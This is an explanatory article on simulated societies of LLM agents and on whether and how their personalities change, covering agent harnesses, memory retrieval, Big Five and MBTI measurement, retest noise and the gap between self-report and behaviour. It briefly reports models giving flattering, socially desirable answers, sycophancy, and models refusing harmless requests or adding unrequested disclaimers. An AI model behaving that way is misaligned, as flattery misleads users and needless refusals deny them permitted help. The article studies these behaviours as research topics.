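# Theory of mind and personality change in simulated societies of AI agents

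## What is a simulated agent society, and what can change in an agent?

A simulated agent society is a computer simulation in which several programs, each running on a large language model (LLM), share an environment and interact over many steps. The environment may be a cartoon town, a social network or a series of paired conversations. Researchers use these simulations to study how news spreads, how conventions form and how groups coordinate. Some also study whether interacting with each other changes the individual agents, for example whether a reserved agent becomes outgoing or copies of one agent become different from each other.

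Simulated agent societies are older than language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. Robert Axelrod showed in the 1980s that norms can emerge among self-interested artificial agents, and Luc Steels showed in 1995 that agents meeting in pairs can develop a shared vocabulary without central control. Those agents followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract signals. LLM agents talk in ordinary language and draw on what their model learned from its training text. Their societies range from a handful of agents to up to a million in OASIS, which simulates Twitter/X and Reddit, although at that size many agents are idle and some actions bypass the language model.

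### How an LLM agent works

On its own, a language model is a function from text to text: a prompt goes in and an answer comes out. It keeps nothing between calls. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, are the same after a million answers as after one. To get an agent, programmers wrap the model in ordinary code, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, define the result by three abilities: it reasons, acts and interacts. The harness runs a loop, and one turn of it goes roughly like this:

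1. The harness begins a prompt with the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every call. These usually include the persona, the text that tells the agent who it is.
2. It adds memory, meaning text that it stored at earlier steps. If there is too much to fit, it has to select.
3. It adds whatever has just happened, such as a message from another agent.
4. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is; at zero the software always takes the likeliest token.
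5. The harness acts on the answer, for instance by delivering a sentence to another agent or walking a character across a map.
6. It writes a record of the event into memory, and the loop starts again.

A persona can be one line or several pages. Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that it should cover traits, values, goals, skills, constraints and boundaries, because a role label alone, such as "caregiver", gives the model too little guidance when priorities conflict.

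### The town of Smallville

The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents in a small cartoon town, Smallville, for two game days. The simulation took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description. One agent, John Lin, runs the pharmacy, likes to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and thinks well of his neighbour Sam Moore. The software split his description at its semicolons and stored each piece as one of his first memories. All 25 agents ran on the same version of ChatGPT, so only text distinguished John from his neighbours.

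Whatever an agent perceives or does then goes into its memory stream, a list of short sentences, each with the time of its creation and of its last use. The list soon outgrows the prompt, and the harness ranks the entries by a simple sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved it, so a memory not retrieved for a game day keeps about 89 per cent of that score. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the memory when it is new; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between vectors representing the memory and the present situation, a standard measure of closeness in meaning. The software rescales the three scores to lie between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and fills the prompt with memories,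 starting with the highest-ranked. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so a memory retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again.

A second process, reflection, turns events into generalisations. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the harness shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks for three high-level questions it could answer from them. The harness then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model for insights, along with the entries that support them. For example, after a student named Klaus Mueller had been reading about gentrification and talking to a librarian, the model generated the statement that he is dedicated to his research. The statement goes back into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on it. This part of the design is especially relevant to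 personality because it turns a few incidents into a statement about character, which then affects what the agent does next.

Planning keeps behaviour coherent over the day. Without it, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. The model drafts the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these down into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans go into memory too. At each step the model determines whether the agent carries on with its plan or reacts to something it has noticed. If the agent reacts by talking, the model generates each agent's lines from a prompt that summarises its memories of the other.

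Most prompts also open with a summary of the agent. The harness rebuilds this summary at intervals from memories of the agent's core characteristics, its occupation and its feelings about its recent progress, but it copies in the name, age and traits unchanged. Eddy Lin is therefore "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" in every summary, though the text around those words can change. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), a proposal for agents that revise themselves, describes the personas in this design as hand-written and fixed, which is accurate for the traits but too strong for the parts rebuilt from memories.

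The town's most famous event was a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and five of the twelve she had invited came. Park and colleagues wanted the agents' behavior to be believable to human raters, and did not test whether any agent's personality had changed.

### How a remark changes an answer

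Suppose two agents, A and B, run on the same model, and B's persona describes a baker who is reserved and careful with money. If someone asks B to host the village quiz, B will most likely decline politely and say it would rather leave that to someone livelier.

Now suppose that A had stopped at the bakery the day before and remarked that B kept the whole queue laughing on Saturday. The harness stored a line in B's memory, "A told B that B kept the queue laughing." When the question about the quiz arrives, that line scores high on recency and relevance, since the line and the question both concern entertaining a crowd. The harness adds it to the prompt, directly below the words about being reserved. This makes a different continuation likely, and B accepts, adding that people seem to enjoy the jokes.

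The acceptance and the quiz are also stored as memories. A reflection that night might read "B enjoys entertaining people", and by the next invitation the agent's prompt will contain three or four such lines. The model's weights have not changed, so if a programmer deletes those lines and repeats the question, the most likely answer is again a refusal.

### What can carry a change

In the loop, the probabilities of B's possible answers depend only on the weights and the prompt. If the weights stay fixed during a run (one complete simulation from start to end), two answers to the same question can differ only because the prompts contained different text or because the random draw gave a different result.

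In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave agents a short personality questionnaire twice. Some of the agents had no conversations in between, so their prompts were the same both times. At temperature zero, which removes random sampling, their scores did not change. At the usual temperature such agents' scores can vary, so any study that reports a change has to show that it is larger than this random variation.

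Sampling can also have a lasting effect. If B accepts an invitation by chance, the acceptance goes into memory and is then treated like any other text there. Two runs with the same agents and the same opening can therefore diverge because one sampled word differs.

The code that selects the text also matters. Van Duijn and colleagues set their students an exercise with two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, who have matching personalities and the same moody manager and differ only in how their memories are retrieved. Dolores's retrieval score has a fourth term, for emotional charge, which counts an unpleasant memory one and a half times as heavily as an equally charged pleasant one. Her prompts will therefore tend to include more unpleasant memories. If she turns sour, the scoring code will be part of the explanation, even though it doesn't change during the day.

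These studies usually keep the model's weights fixed, but there are exceptions. Researchers can retrain a model on an agent's experiences as they accumulate, though van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most interactive uses. The weights can also change without the experimenters noticing if they rent a model over the internet, because the provider may replace it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' additional comparisons, the runs with conversation and the runs without it used different names to call a DeepSeek model, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Different weights could therefore explain part of any difference between the two groups. Their main experiment avoids this problem because they ran its model on their own machines.

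### Personality, traits, states and theory of mind

Psychologists use "personality" to mean the ways of thinking, feeling and acting that distinguish one person from another and persist across situations. The Big Five, the most common scheme for describing personality, places each person on five scales. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas; conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline; extraversion is sociability and energy; agreeableness is warmth and readiness to cooperate; neuroticism is proneness to worry and low mood. Researchers score people with questionnaires, which they now also give to LLM agents. Some designers also write Big Five scores directly into an agent's persona.

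Each of the five is a trait, which is a lasting tendency, whereas a state is a momentary condition. Someone high in neuroticism worries easily year after year, but even a calm person can be anxious on the morning of an exam.

The distinction between traits and states is harder to draw in an agent. Gürcan and Challenger recommend that designers build it in. Their Persona Core holds what should stay stable, such as role, enduring traits and values, and their Persona State holds current priorities, relationships and interpretations, which the harness refreshes at each step from stores outside the model. Both parts still reach the model as words in a prompt, so whether B the baker has acquired a trait depends on how long the effect lasts and how many situations it appears in. If B is jovial only about the quiz, or only until the flattering line is no longer retrieved, "state" is the better word.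 An outgoing manner that appears weeks later, in a conversation about flour prices, would be a better candidate for a trait.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends. The classic test uses a story about a false belief. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues give, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while Maxi is out playing, his mother moves it to a green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. To answer "blue", the child has to set aside where the chocolate is and keep track of what Maxi thinks. In the original study, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 per cent of the 6- to 9-year-olds. A right answer from a language model is weaker evidence, because the story and its solution are widely available online and probably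 in the training data.

B changed its mind about the quiz because a line of praise entered the prompt and made another line more likely. This required no theory of mind. B would be using theory of mind if its model inferred that A believes B is an entertainer, and B then acted to live up to that belief or correct it.

### Four things that go by the name of personality change

Studies that report changing personalities in agent societies are often reporting quite different events.

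One of the four is differentiation, in which agents begin alike and grow apart. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) start from the idea that the community comes first and individuality follows. They gave their agents no individual differences in advance, and report that differences in behaviour, emotion and personality type appeared through interaction. Zheng and colleagues use stricter starting conditions. Their agents share the same model, system prompt and settings, differ at most in a private briefing document, and converse in groups of eight for 30 rounds. Differentiation is the most striking of the four when it occurs, because nobody has told these agents who to be. It is also the easiest to confuse with chance, since random draws alone will make identical agents differ somewhat.

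Losing an assigned persona is the opposite change. A designer makes the agents different at the start, and the question is whether they stay in character. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Baltaji and colleagues in which agents representing different nations collaborated and debated. The agents gave in to what looked like peer pressure, and some lost track of their personas and opinions. A group can become more uniform in this way, which would not contradict another experiment in which identical agents became more varied.

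In other simulations the change is part of the program. A designer may store extraversion as a number and update it after every conversation, for example by the rule

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × score suggested by the latest conversation

where the 0.9 is a kind of inertia. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* objects that earlier work on emergent individuality has no adjustable inertia of this sort and no loop in which reflection revises the self, so that the mechanism behind the differences stays implicit and nobody can switch it off to see what happens. The objection is a fair one. The price of meeting it is that the bare fact of change is no longer a discovery, because the rule guarantees it. What such a simulation can still reveal is where the rule leads once many agents apply it to one another.

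Selection across generations can change a population without changing any individual agent. In EvolutionaryAgent, a system that van Duijn and colleagues summarise, agents that conform better to the prevailing social norms are more likely to reproduce, and their strategies spread. The researchers set the initial norms and the direction in which norms should develop. If agreeable agents reproduce more than disagreeable ones, average agreeableness rises, even if each agent keeps its original character.

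An example from Smallville shows why the interpretation is contested. Other agents kept bringing Isabella ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. The ideas did not fit her character, but she rarely refused, and when an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues write that the interests of others had shaped her own. They also suspect that instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, made all the agents too obliging. Either account fits, because there is no record of how Isabella would have answered before the party or after two days alone.

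The same uncertainty applies to every report that agents' personalities have changed in a shared world. Did the interaction cause the change, and did the agents' inferences about one another contribute to it? Does the change resemble the way people develop? Is it a real dynamic of the system, or is it role-play, in which agents produce words that fit a described character, following patterns already set by the prompts and training data?

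## How is a change in an agent's personality measured?

Researchers usually give the agent the same personality inventory, a questionnaire with fixed items and scoring, before and after it goes through some events or conversations, then compare the scores. In SocCogEval, the test procedure of Zheng and colleagues, the agent is prompted to reply with only ten whole numbers from 1 to 5. The test software keeps the questions and answers out of the agent's memory, because remembering the first test might itself change the agent.

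### Items, scores and types

Big Five inventories consist of Likert items, which are statements rated on a scale of agreement, usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A typical item is "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable." An agent's score on a trait is the average of its answers to the items for that trait.

Some items are scored in reverse. Agreeing with "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is a sign of low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. Inventories mix both kinds of item because some respondents agree with almost anything. If an agent answers 4 to one extraversion item of each kind, reverse scoring makes its average 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 4, which would make it look like an extravert.

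The common inventories differ mainly in length. The BFI-10, a short form of the Big Five Inventory, has two items per trait; the BFI-44 has eight to ten; the NEO-FFI has twelve. A one-point change in one answer moves a BFI-10 trait score by 0.5 but a BFI-44 score by only about 0.1. Even among people, scores from different populations are not always comparable. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the NEO-FFI's items grouped into the same traits across cultures, but equal scores did not reliably indicate equal levels of a trait. Comparing an agent's scores with its own earlier scores is therefore safer than comparing them with those of a person or an agent on another model.

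The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a poor tool for measuring change. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, describe it as a forced-choice test. The respondent picks one of two answers to each question and is placed on one side of each of four divisions, such as extraversion and introversion, which together give one of 16 types. If 21 questions decided between extraversion and introversion, an agent with 11 extraverted answers would become an introvert, with a new type, by changing one of them. Another agent could go from 11 extraverted answers to 20 and keep its label. Having four divisions makes the type even less stable. If an agent near the middle of all four has a one in five chance of switching sides on each when retested, it keeps its full type only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Reports that agents came to differ in type, such as that of Takata,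 Masumori and Ikegami, are therefore hard to judge without the answers behind the labels.

### Drift and direction

Suppose that B, the baker who received the compliment, takes the BFI-10 before and after a week in the village.

| Trait | Before | After | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
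| Neuroticism | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Openness | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues add up the last column:

drift = sum over the five traits of |score after − score before|

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. B's drift is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. A change of one point in each of three of its ten answers would be enough to produce that drift.

Drift has no direction. One of the agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also had a drift of 1.5, but its extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5. To find out whether a group moved one way, researchers calculate a second number for each trait:

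signed mean change = average over all agents of (score after − score before)

The signed mean change can hide individual drift because increases and decreases cancel out. Suppose two agents both start at 3.0 on extraversion, and one rises to 4.0 while the other falls to 2.0. The signed mean change is zero, although each agent has drifted by 1.0. Two other agents that start at 2.0 and 4.0 and both end at 3.0 would give the same signed mean and the same individual drift, even though their scores have converged. To show differentiation, researchers also have to measure how far apart the agents are before and after.

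### Retest noise

Drift measures the size of a change without its sign, so chance movements add up instead of cancelling. Even an agent to which nothing has happened will usually show some drift, called retest noise. When Zheng and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, agents that had held no conversations still drifted by an average of 0.76 in one scenario and 0.71 in the other. Among agents that had neither conversations nor briefing documents, only one in 24 got the same scores twice in the first scenario, and five in 24 in the second.

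If B's retest noise is 1.0, the week in the village can account for only 0.5 of B's drift of 1.5. One agent is also too small a sample, because chance might produce a drift of 0.5 on one occasion and 1.5 on the next. Researchers therefore have to compare averages over groups of agents and over several runs.

Even then the subtraction is only approximate. If events raise a trait by 0.5, and chance adds or subtracts another 0.5 with equal probability, the measured change is 1.0 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average size is 0.5. Chance alone would also give an average size of 0.5, so subtracting it leaves zero even though events changed the trait. The signed mean does show the change, because +1.0 and 0 average to +0.5, which is a good reason to report both the signed mean and the average size.

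Retest noise also varies widely between models. Zheng and colleagues gave two models the same prompt twice and measured a drift of 0.55 for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.85 for GLM-4.7-Flash, compared with 5.67 for random answers. This method therefore could not have detected a modest personality change in GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Order, wording and flattering answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes retest noise but doesn't make the scores dependable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, where they gave inventories to 25 open models, using 250 different item orders and, in most experiments, a temperature of zero. The models answered one item at a time with their earlier answers still in the prompt, so a new order changed the context for each question.

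Just reordering the items could shift the scores considerably. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same item had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In the largest models, rewording the items caused more variation than reordering them. The researchers also rewrote the items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were about as unstable as before.

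By a rough calculation, a standard deviation of 0.3 in each answer can produce a drift of about 1.2 on the BFI-10 even if the agent has not changed. This assumes that a researcher changes the order of the items between the two tests and that each answer varies independently by this amount. Each trait score is the average of two answers, so its standard deviation is about 0.21. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 and an average size of about 0.24, which adds up to 1.2 over five traits. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for the BFI-44, so the longer inventory is worth using when the expected effect is small.

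Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the wording fixed, but the rest of the prompt still changes. After a week in the village, B's prompt contains new memories. If the order of a few questions can change a score, any new text might change it too, whatever the text is about. Tosato and colleagues found that leaving earlier questions and answers in the prompt made models with fewer than 50 billion weights more variable and the four larger models more consistent.

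Language models also tend to give answers that make them look good. A 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, cited in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found this bias in Big Five surveys. The results of Tosato and colleagues fit the same pattern. Larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, sometimes beyond the range usual in people. This bias makes change harder to interpret. An agent that starts at 4.9 on agreeableness has almost no room to rise, so any disturbance is likely to lower its score. If a group's average falls, the agents may have become less agreeable, or their new memories may simply have weakened the model's bias toward answers that make it look good.

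### Instruments other than questionnaires

The most direct alternative is to watch what the agent does. In a simulated village, a researcher could count how many invitations B accepts or how many conversations it starts. Other researchers use set tasks, such as the Columbia Card Task, in which a player turns over cards for points and risks hitting a losing card. The number of cards turned over measures the player's appetite for risk.

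Language analysis uses text that the agent has produced anyway. The program LIWC-22 sorts words into categories such as politeness, negation and positive emotion, and calculates what percentage of the text falls into each. The count takes little computation and is exactly repeatable, but it mostly ignores context, so a sarcastic "great" counts as positive.

Researchers can also ask another language model to read the transcripts and rate the agent's personality, but its ratings may differ from people's. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), on one dimension, responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) A model's self-report and another model's rating may agree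 because of something the two models share, so their agreement is weak evidence about how people would see the agent.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure a trait from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They record activations for responses that display the trait and for responses that do not, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction called a persona vector. The further new activations lie along it, the more strongly the trait is present by this measure. Tosato and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues, who used persona vectors in 2025 to monitor traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The method does not require the agent to describe itself, but it depends on the examples that define the trait, and outsiders cannot use it on models whose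 weights are private.

### Do the answers match the behaviour?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the largest scale so far. They collected 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of agents at work) from 21 public benchmarks. The tasks included programming, research and customer dialogue, and were not designed to reveal personality. After discarding unsuitable records and taking at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, they kept 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses. They excluded runs with several agents, so their results cover only single-agent runs.

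The researchers had a language model label what the agent did at each step of a trajectory, using a fixed list of behaviours such as planning, executing and evaluating. They turned the labels into 211 features, such as how often planning followed evaluation, and used LIWC-22 to compute another 107 for each trajectory. They then removed the average effects of task and harness, and kept the 79 of the 318 features that passed three tests. A model had to show the feature to a similar degree in two random halves of its runs on a task, differences between models had to carry over from one task to another, and the feature had to distinguish between models.

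The researchers used factor analysis, a technique for finding features that rise and fall together, to reduce these to six dimensions, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step. When the researchers left out each of the 12 types of task in turn and repeated the analysis, the planful and deliberate dimensions reappeared every time, which suggests that the models have stable habits.

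Those habits barely correlated with what the models reported about themselves. The average absolute correlation between the six dimensions and the Big Five scores was 0.11. The energetic dimension correlated with extraversion at 0.07, and the planful one with conscientiousness at 0.12. The strongest correlation between a dimension and its natural counterpart, responsible and agreeableness, had a magnitude of 0.20 but was in the wrong direction. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and colleagues give about 0.30 as the typical correlation for people.

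The behavioural measures in this comparison also have weaknesses. A human annotator who labelled 56 of the steps agreed only weakly with the language model (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The names of the dimensions also overstate what is measured, since a model counts as "responsible" largely for writing "we", "you" and "please". But bad labelling cannot explain the whole gap, because four of the six dimensions use word counts instead of labels.

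Zhao and colleagues compared models with one another, which is a more serious limitation for studying change. Even if answers miss some differences between models, a change in one agent's answers might still accompany a change in its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt within each of 11 models and checked whether answers and behaviour moved together. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the strongest correlations between Big Five answers and behaviour were 0.06 to 0.07. Such weak correlations might not be unique to language models, because broad traits also predict particular acts poorly in people, with correlations that the researchers say rarely exceed 0.20.

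Questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, predicted behaviour much better. Their average correlation with behaviour on the three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. But the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the model's answers were still in the prompt when it acted. When Kocielnik and colleagues put them in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the one for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. In the sycophancy task, at least, answering the questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Across the three tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour.

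Personas widen the gap between agents' self-reports and their behaviour, which matters because most simulated societies use them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that character descriptions made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the models that had lost it. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern: in 12 of 14 models, self-reports followed an assigned personality more closely than decisions did. For example, an agent with an outgoing persona may describe itself as outgoing on a questionnaire but still decline an invitation to a quiz.

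The inventories may perform poorly because their items were written for people. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models were highly consistent, but they correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour at only 0.09 on average. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

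### What a questionnaire result licenses

The most thorough defence of inventories is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models. They combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats to make 1,250 versions of the prompt. They presented each item separately to rule out order effects, and recorded the option the model rated most probable as its answer. They then checked, as psychologists do with any new test, whether items for the same trait agree, whether two inventories give similar results, and whether the scores relate to other measures as they do in people.

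In GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, scores on a 300-item inventory and on the BFI-44 correlated at 0.90 on average, and agreeable profiles scored low on questionnaires about aggression, as agreeable people do. In models without instruction tuning, the correlations between the two inventories were near zero. Adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the prompt could raise or lower a trait, and the effect also appeared in social media posts that the models wrote.

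This is good evidence that a capable model can keep a described character consistent across hundreds of questions. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because most of the outside measures were questionnaires too. The posts are an exception, but the same adjectives shaped both the posts and the scores. In an agent society, a change in personality has to come from accumulated memories, which nobody wrote as instructions about personality.

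Bai and colleagues give a different reason for using human inventories. They argue that an agent meant to stand in for a person should take the test that the person would take, whether or not the model has a personality of its own. They also found that more detailed personas gave more stable scores. This is a reasonable case for using the inventories, but it doesn't show whether the agent will act in line with its answers.

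Suppose that B and other agents like it drift clearly more than copies that spent no week in the village, and that both groups had the same model, items, wording and order. A researcher may conclude that what happened during the week changed how these agents answer personality questions. Zheng and colleagues claim little more than this about their own results, which they interpret as a change in the model's "role-conditioned responses". To say that B has become more outgoing, the researcher would have to see it accept more invitations when the questionnaire is not in its prompt. To call the change a trait, the researcher would also have to find it later and in unrelated situations.

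## Do identical agents develop different personalities by talking to each other?

The best-known evidence that identical agents develop different personalities by talking to each other is *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, published in December 2024 by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami of the University of Tokyo. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how ties form among 50 agents, cites it for the claim that initially similar agents develop distinct measured personalities by interacting, but the experiment supports a weaker claim.

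### Ten agents on an empty grid

Takata and colleagues placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. An agent that walked off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. They all ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in July 2023, at a temperature of 0.7. At the start, the agents had no personas, tasks or memories, so their prompts differed only in the agent's number and coordinates.

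At each step, the software calls the model three times for every agent. First, the agent writes a message, which the software delivers to all agents within five squares in any direction, including diagonally. The agent then writes a summary of its situation, based on its previous summary and the messages that have just arrived. This summary replaces the old one and is the agent's only memory. Last, the agent chooses to move one square or stay where it is. By a rough calculation, an agent placed at random starts with an average of only 0.4 others in range. An agent with no others in range receives the text "No Messages".

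This gives identical agents an easy way to become different. They start on different squares and meet different neighbours, so their summaries soon diverge.

### Caves, treasure and hashtags

The agents soon began to describe things that were not there. At step 4, one agent told the others about a nearby cave system that could provide shelter. Later messages mentioned a hidden treasure at step 10, trees in a peculiar pattern at step 16 and an oddly shaped hill at step 19. These are hallucinations, meaning model output with no basis in the input. They spread among agents within range of each other, so one cluster talked about the cave and the hill while another talked about the treasure and the trees.

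Hashtags spread in the same way. Agent 0 used "#cooperation" and "#competition" at step 1, its neighbour agent 1 picked them up, and agent 8 adopted them after joining the cluster. Takata and colleagues interpret this as the formation of a social norm. Copying is a simpler explanation, because the harness pastes every received message into the prompt and language models readily reuse phrases from their prompts. Showing that a hashtag had become a norm would require further evidence, such as agents objecting when a newcomer left it out.

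The researchers also varied how far messages could travel, from 0 squares, which blocked them all, to 25, which let them reach every agent on the grid, and ran each setting ten times. Agents rarely chose to stay put without messages and did so more often with them, though less so at the widest ranges. Hashtags disappeared quickly without messages and lasted longest when the range was limited. Invented objects became more common as the range grew. Because the rest of the set-up was the same, this is decent evidence that messages changed what the agents wrote and did.

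The invented objects also ended up in the agents' memories. By step 100, agent 0's summary described an alliance of ten agents looking for hidden treasure, with rotating leadership, a way of combining votes with consensus, and regular check-ins. Agent 0 was proposing to lead the investigation of the trees.

### From one type to five others

The agents took a 93-question MBTI test before the first step and again after the hundredth. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. At the end, four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and one each was ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ, so every agent had changed type. Takata and colleagues interpret the ENTJs as leaders and the ISTJs as followers, and suggest that the agents had taken on different roles in the group.

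Counting the letters separately shows what kind of change this was.

| Scale | Before | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted (I) / extraverted (E) | 10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Intuitive (N) / sensing (S) | 10 / 0 | 3 / 7 |
| Feeling (F) / thinking (T) | 9 / 1 | 2 / 8 |
| Judging (J) / perceiving (P) | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

The agents grew apart on introversion. On feeling and thinking, most of them moved in the same direction, and the group was nearly as uniform at the end as at the start, so the agents changed but hardly differentiated. No agent switched between judging and perceiving. The initial scores on the first three scales were close to 50 per cent, so small differences in the answers could change a letter. Because all ten agents shared one world and influenced each other, the table is one observation rather than ten.

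Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. At the first test, agents 0 to 7 gave the same answers to every question, which suggests that the model answered quite consistently when its prompts were nearly the same. At the second test, even agents with the same type gave different answers. By then the prompts had changed a great deal, because a full summary like agent 0's had replaced the statement in the memory section that the agent had no memory. After a page about voting systems and rotating leadership, the model may be more likely to choose the answers of a brisk organiser. The first test also suggests that a small change in the prompt can be enough to change the answers. Agents 8 and 9 differed from the others only in their numbers and coordinates, yet both answered some questions differently, and agent 9 came out as a different type.

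ENTJ was the most common type in the runs at every range, including 0, where the agents wrote summaries for 100 steps without receiving any messages. So part of the shift away from INFJ did not require conversation. The main run is consistent with this, since agents 3 and 7, which seem to have stayed outside any cluster throughout, both ended as ENTJ. But agent 8 joined a cluster and also became ENTJ, so these cases are only suggestive.

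More personality types appeared when agents could receive messages than when they could not. This is the comparison that supports the paper's title, because it suggests that receiving messages makes the agents' answers more varied. But Takata and colleagues report it without a statistical test, and the number of types is a crude measure, since a type held by one agent adds as much to the count as a type held by twenty.

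It also doesn't show whether the agents themselves differ or only their text does. If the agents differ, their personality types should remain when a researcher removes their summaries before the test. If only the text differs, two agents that swap summaries should also swap types. Nobody tried either test, or replaced the messages with unrelated text, such as news items, which might have produced just as many types. Zheng and colleagues' later experiment with cloned agents comes closer, because it varies conversation and private reading separately.

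### Conversation can also make agents more alike

Takata and colleagues also compared the agents' memories and messages by converting each text into a vector that represents its meaning. The memories differed from agent to agent, but the messages clustered around a few shared topics. Some of the variation in the memories may be trivial, because a memory summary can open with the agent's own number and position.

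The same team found a similar pattern in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). In this classic puzzle, a bar is pleasant only if not too many people go, so everyone has to guess what the others will do. Agents in the same group again came to send similar messages, while their memories stayed individual. Some agents remained outside the bar to the end, and one took on what the researchers call an altruistic role, urging the others to keep "spreading good vibes". The researchers stress that nobody programmed this role, but it is weak evidence of a new character because a model trained to be helpful and friendly is likely to write such things anyway.

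*OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that had their own websites and online accounts, and measured how easily they could be told apart by the content of their texts. In work that the agents directed themselves, this measure rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In their Discord conversations it stayed near zero, because the agents had settled into a shared way of talking. The researchers say that the differences in self-directed work reflect what each agent was concerned with and did, not a stable personality. They also changed the system during the run, and say that they cannot cleanly separate what emerged on its own from the effects of one of their interventions.

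In these three studies, agents that talk to each other come to sound alike but differ in what they write for themselves. This is compatible with Takata and colleagues' account, in which each agent retains in memory a different part of the conversation. Whether a researcher finds that agents have grown apart therefore depends on which texts the researcher examines.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) compared seven agents in a group with the same agents working alone. In the group, 64.3 per cent of messages showed at least one of the behaviours the researchers were looking for, compared with 4.2 per cent in isolation. The researchers conclude that the differences emerge from interaction. However, the behaviours include agreeing, leading and making small talk. An agent on its own has nobody to agree with or lead, so a large part of the gap follows from how the behaviours are defined.

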